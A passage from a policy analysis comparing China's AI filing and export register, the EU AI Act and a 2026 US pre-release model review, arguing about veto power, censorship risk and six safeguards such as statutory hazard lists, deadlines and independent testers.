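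The Chinese export register has worked quickly so far. Six days after the ministry announced it, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration and the procedures for open-source release and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, although the post uses the word registration. The difference may not matter to a company that can't export until it has registered, as long as officials keep responding within a week. According to the same post, government departments had worked on the draft since the first half of the year, so it may not have been a response to the American letter of 12 June.

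China's generative AI filing is legally closer to the EU's AI Act than to the American review of 2026. The EU and China both impose binding duties through published texts, and both let officials take a service off the market. In the weeks before a launch, however, the Chinese process is more like the American review, in which officials try the model, help choose its first users and may ask the company to wait. A European developer that has sent its notice can launch while the AI Office is still reading it.

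The second comparison matters more because critics and supporters are arguing about the power to hold back a launch. By that measure, American practice in June and July 2026 was closer to China's than the EU Act is. But the CAC has completed reviews of more than 1,200 services, many of them small, while the known American interventions concern two of the world's leading developers. The two countries' reviews also look for different things.

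### Harms of design and harms of politics

Critics blame the Chinese system for long delays, unexplained decisions, favoring large companies and censorship. Another country that adopted the procedure would face some of the same harms, and the American events help to show which ones.

One-party rule cannot be the only cause of unexplained decisions, because US officials also restricted models without published criteria, and the public never saw the evidence. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) criticizes the department for negotiating the end of the ban privately and leaving the next company without clear guidance. The two political systems have little in common, but in both, the design of AI oversight let officials delay or stop a model without meeting a public standard or giving public reasons.

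Early notice alone does not cause the same harm. European developers must notify the Commission, often months before launch, but this has not yet given the Commission a veto.

Delays are partly due to inexperience, since Chinese regulators improved with practice, according to Sheehan. A government that copied the procedure should expect its slowest and least sensible decisions in the first years, while its staff are learning. The advantage for large companies would last longer than these early problems, because a small applicant has to prepare much the same documents as a large one.

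The censorship in China's approval process comes mainly from politics rather than from the procedure. The Party decides which political answers are unacceptable, and another state could run the same procedure with questions about cyberattacks. But the design does make censorship easier to extend, because the list of risks is in a technical standard that officials can revise without a vote in a legislature. That would let China add tests of dangerous capabilities, or let a Western government using the same design add questions about politics.

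The case against China's model therefore justifies rejecting its open-ended files, its unrecorded refusals and the list that officials can rewrite alone. It gives little reason to reject early notice and testing, which other countries can adopt without those features.

### Learning from the process and adapting the review

In a Foreign Policy article published shortly before a closed forum on AI in September 2023, Sheehan advised the US Senate to reject the ideology in China's rules but learn from their structure and how officials developed them. Senate leader Chuck Schumer was planning one law to cover national security, jobs, misinformation and several other subjects. Chinese regulators had instead addressed one problem at a time and reused tools such as the registry and the labels. Sheehan suggested that Congress start with one or two problems, such as realistic deepfakes, and develop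 tools that later laws could use, such as model audits.

Congress did not do this, but the states have come closer. New York and Illinois reused California's definitions, and Illinois added an audit. American states often build on one another's laws, so they did not need a Chinese example.

Sheehan admires China's reuse of the registry, while Loesel fears it. Chinese officials carried the registry's filing duty into the generative AI rules and then used it to withhold approval. In 2026 Sheehan praised Chinese regulation as "small, fast, flexible" and noted that it leaves many details to technical standards. This flexibility let officials correct their mistakes quickly, but it also let them acquire a veto that the published rules never clearly gave them. A country that wants quick corrections without such a veto needs to define in law what officials may do with a filing and leave only the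 tests flexible.

Sheehan's other argument, that regulation and competitiveness can coexist, is sound but modest. He thinks capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy. If he is right, China's success shows only that any harm from its rules was too small to outweigh the country's other strengths.

Madeline Carr, who studies the politics of cybersecurity, argued in 2026 that China already performs some of the functions that Western governments now want. Chinese officials do keep a record of services, see models before the public does and delay their launch. There is much less public evidence that they can measure whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, which the American review was set up to find out.

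MacCarthy thinks China could adapt its review to safety, and he wants the United States to match it. Under his proposal, a neutral standards body would write tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would run them on every model, including Chinese open ones, and certify those that passed. Otherwise, he expects each country to ban the other's models, which would be expensive for American companies too. He cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

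His plan needs a test that both governments trust, and neither has one. The American benchmark is classified, so Washington can hardly share it with Beijing, and China's published test covers none of the three dangers. Accepting each other's certificates would require Americans to trust the CAC, a censorship agency, and Chinese officials to trust the NSA, a spy agency.

Both countries nevertheless have reasons to try. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In early November an official at China's economic planning agency said the country intended to build security measures into AI development. The two governments have also agreed to a regular dialogue, which was MacCarthy's first step. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express the most practical subjects to start with were incident notification,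 uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals. Working on these subjects does not require either side to accept the other's certificates.

### Does a narrow review widen into control of speech?

Loesel argued in May 2026, before Trump signed the June order, that a review able to hold up a company's revenue gives officials leverage, even if the people who created it meant it to be light. In his account, officials then use that leverage to demand more. They might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons. A later administration might ask for a model that produces no output it considers harmful, or ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

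The Chinese record supports the first step, because a filing became an approval there when officials withheld something that companies needed. The American request to delay GPT-5.6 is a second, shorter example. Some supporters of regulation welcome the prospect, including the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which praises the June order's benchmark as a basis for a workable mandatory regime.

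China's rules targeted content from the start, so its record does not support the claim that a pure safety review can turn into censorship. Chinese officials gained more power over launches, but the main purpose of that power was still to control content.

Chinese regulation has since expanded from censorship into consumer protection. Sheehan lists labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and AI-related job losses among the newer concerns. This gives Loesel some indirect support, since it shows a government finding new uses for its powers over AI. But the expansion is poor evidence that another government will move from cybersecurity to censorship.

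In a true example, lawmakers would have limited a review to physical or computer hazards, but officials would hold up a launch until the developer changed what its model said about a lawful political subject. A letter containing the demand would be the clearest proof.

Without a letter, researchers could ask several versions of many models the same political questions. If the answers of reviewed models moved towards the government's position shortly before clearance, while those of similar unreviewed models stayed the same, official pressure would be a likely explanation. However, some companies might have changed their models without being asked, to please the government.

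Trump's order against "woke AI" is the nearest American candidate for a safety rule that became a speech rule, though it isn't one. It dates from July 2025, almost a year before the release review, and concerns the models that federal agencies buy. A government has more freedom to choose its own software than to decide what the public may use. The Center for American Progress nonetheless cites the order as a reason to fear secret demands about content. The order shows that the administration running the review cares about the politics of models' answers, and a developer with a federal contract and a model under review might adjust those answers before being asked.

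The restrictions on Anthropic point to another danger, which is that officials could use a security power to punish a company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three disputed explanations for the restrictions. One is the jailbreak. Another is that Anthropic had shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The third is its quarrel with the Pentagon over the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. If the third were right, officials would have punished Anthropic in a dispute over military contracts. That would be a serious abuse, but not control over a model's answers to the public.

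Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the wider pattern in June as a "shadow AI policy", made without clear rules through interventions in individual companies. That pattern fits Loesel's point about leverage better than his point about speech.

American companies also have a protection that Chinese ones lack. US courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish, so a developer could challenge an openly political condition. But it would have to know about the condition, be able to prove it and be willing to sue.

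Loesel proposes keeping testing voluntary and leaving it to CAISI. This would not have prevented the June ban, since Anthropic was already taking part in such testing. A voluntary scheme protects developers only if officials can't easily use another power when they dislike the result. Loesel is right that a light review can turn into a veto, but his evidence doesn't show that a safety review will turn into censorship.

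### Safeguards for a review limited to safety

Six safeguards could keep a safety review from becoming an unlimited veto or a control on speech. Several already exist, but in different systems.

| Safeguard | Where it is in force | Where it is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards named in a statute | California, New York and Illinois; more broadly in the EU | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's framework |
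| Published criteria | China's filing, for content; the EU, for which models it covers | FRONTIER Act, in general terms |
| Deadlines for officials | China's registry, though the generative AI filing overruns them | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act |
| Written reasons | EU; China's registry, for incomplete filings | FRONTIER Act, for final orders |
| Court review | EU; US state penalties | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's framework |
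| Independent tester | Illinois from 2028, but only to audit procedures | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's framework |

The middle column does not include the American review of 2026. The June order limits its benchmark to cyber skills, but a president can rewrite an order without anyone else's approval.

The FRONTIER Act has the most complete set, and its text is still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models.

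A closed list of named hazards offers the most direct protection for speech. A statute could let officials consider whether a model helps someone make a virus more contagious, but forbid them to consider opinions about vaccination policy in its output. If the list included a vague phrase such as "harm to national security", officials could consider those opinions after all. The drawback of a closed list is that Congress would have to vote before officials could act on a new kind of danger.

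Publishing the criteria for restricting models would conflict with secrecy less than officials may claim. The Atlantic Council wants the public to know which abilities trigger a review, what separates a fixable bug from an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Technical details could stay classified. For example, officials could announce that they will restrict any model that takes over a defended company network without human help in one in five attempts, but keep the test network's design secret. Attackers would learn little from this. Developers might aim for a score just below the limit, so officials would need to vary the network and repeat the test.

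China can publish more about its test because the test covers forbidden topics. Telling people that a chatbot must not praise separatism does not help them attack anything, but giving them a full set of cyberattack tasks and solutions might.

Deadlines need a default outcome, because companies gain little from a time limit if the review can continue past it. If developers could launch when time ran out, officials would have to decide by the deadline or let the launch go ahead. This rule would also let a dangerous model through if the testers were short of staff, so officials would need a separate emergency power to stop a launch, with a higher standard of proof.

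The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the ban on Fable 5, which the department lifted after 18 days. Advance notice and a written finding would have helped more, because Anthropic could have contested the evidence before it lost its customers. None of these protections would have applied to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI received a request, not an order. A statute would also have to cover informal pressure, perhaps by requiring officials to record every request to delay a launch and send the record to Congress.

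Publishing written reasons can expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it, so officials could publish a short version and give the full one to people with security clearance. The Atlantic Council proposes sending each finding to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, so from January the committees' leaders will have a political motive to question a weak finding. That motive would be weaker whenever one party held both Congress and the presidency.

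A government has little reason to keep the evidence from the developer, which already has the model and must repair the flaw. Anthropic could test the government's claim about Fable 5 only because it had learned what the jailbreak was.

Secrecy does more harm to court review. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but a company that can't see the evidence can't point out mistakes in it, so the judge may defer to the agency. Letting the developer's security-cleared staff see the evidence would reduce this problem, though it would favour companies large enough to employ such staff.

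An independent tester is the hardest safeguard to provide. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that the Commerce Department's export control bureau act only on a written CAISI finding. This would separate the testers from the officials who impose restrictions, but both answer to the same Commerce Secretary. CAISI also lacks money and a confirmed director. The council adds that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to punishment, so the duty to undergo review should not depend on what they choose to share.

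Private testers have the opposite conflict of interest if developers pay them. Illinois reduces this conflict by banning fees that depend on the result. The six companies that signed the White House accord also promised third-party evaluations, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page, which leaves little room for rules on who qualifies as independent. Testers of dangerous capabilities would need security clearances, and a government could deny them to its critics.

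If a benchmark is secret, the public can't tell whether all its questions concern cyberattacks or some concern politics. An independent tester, unlike the other safeguards, could still check this. With security clearance, the tester could read every question and certify that each concerns a hazard named in the statute, without revealing any of them.
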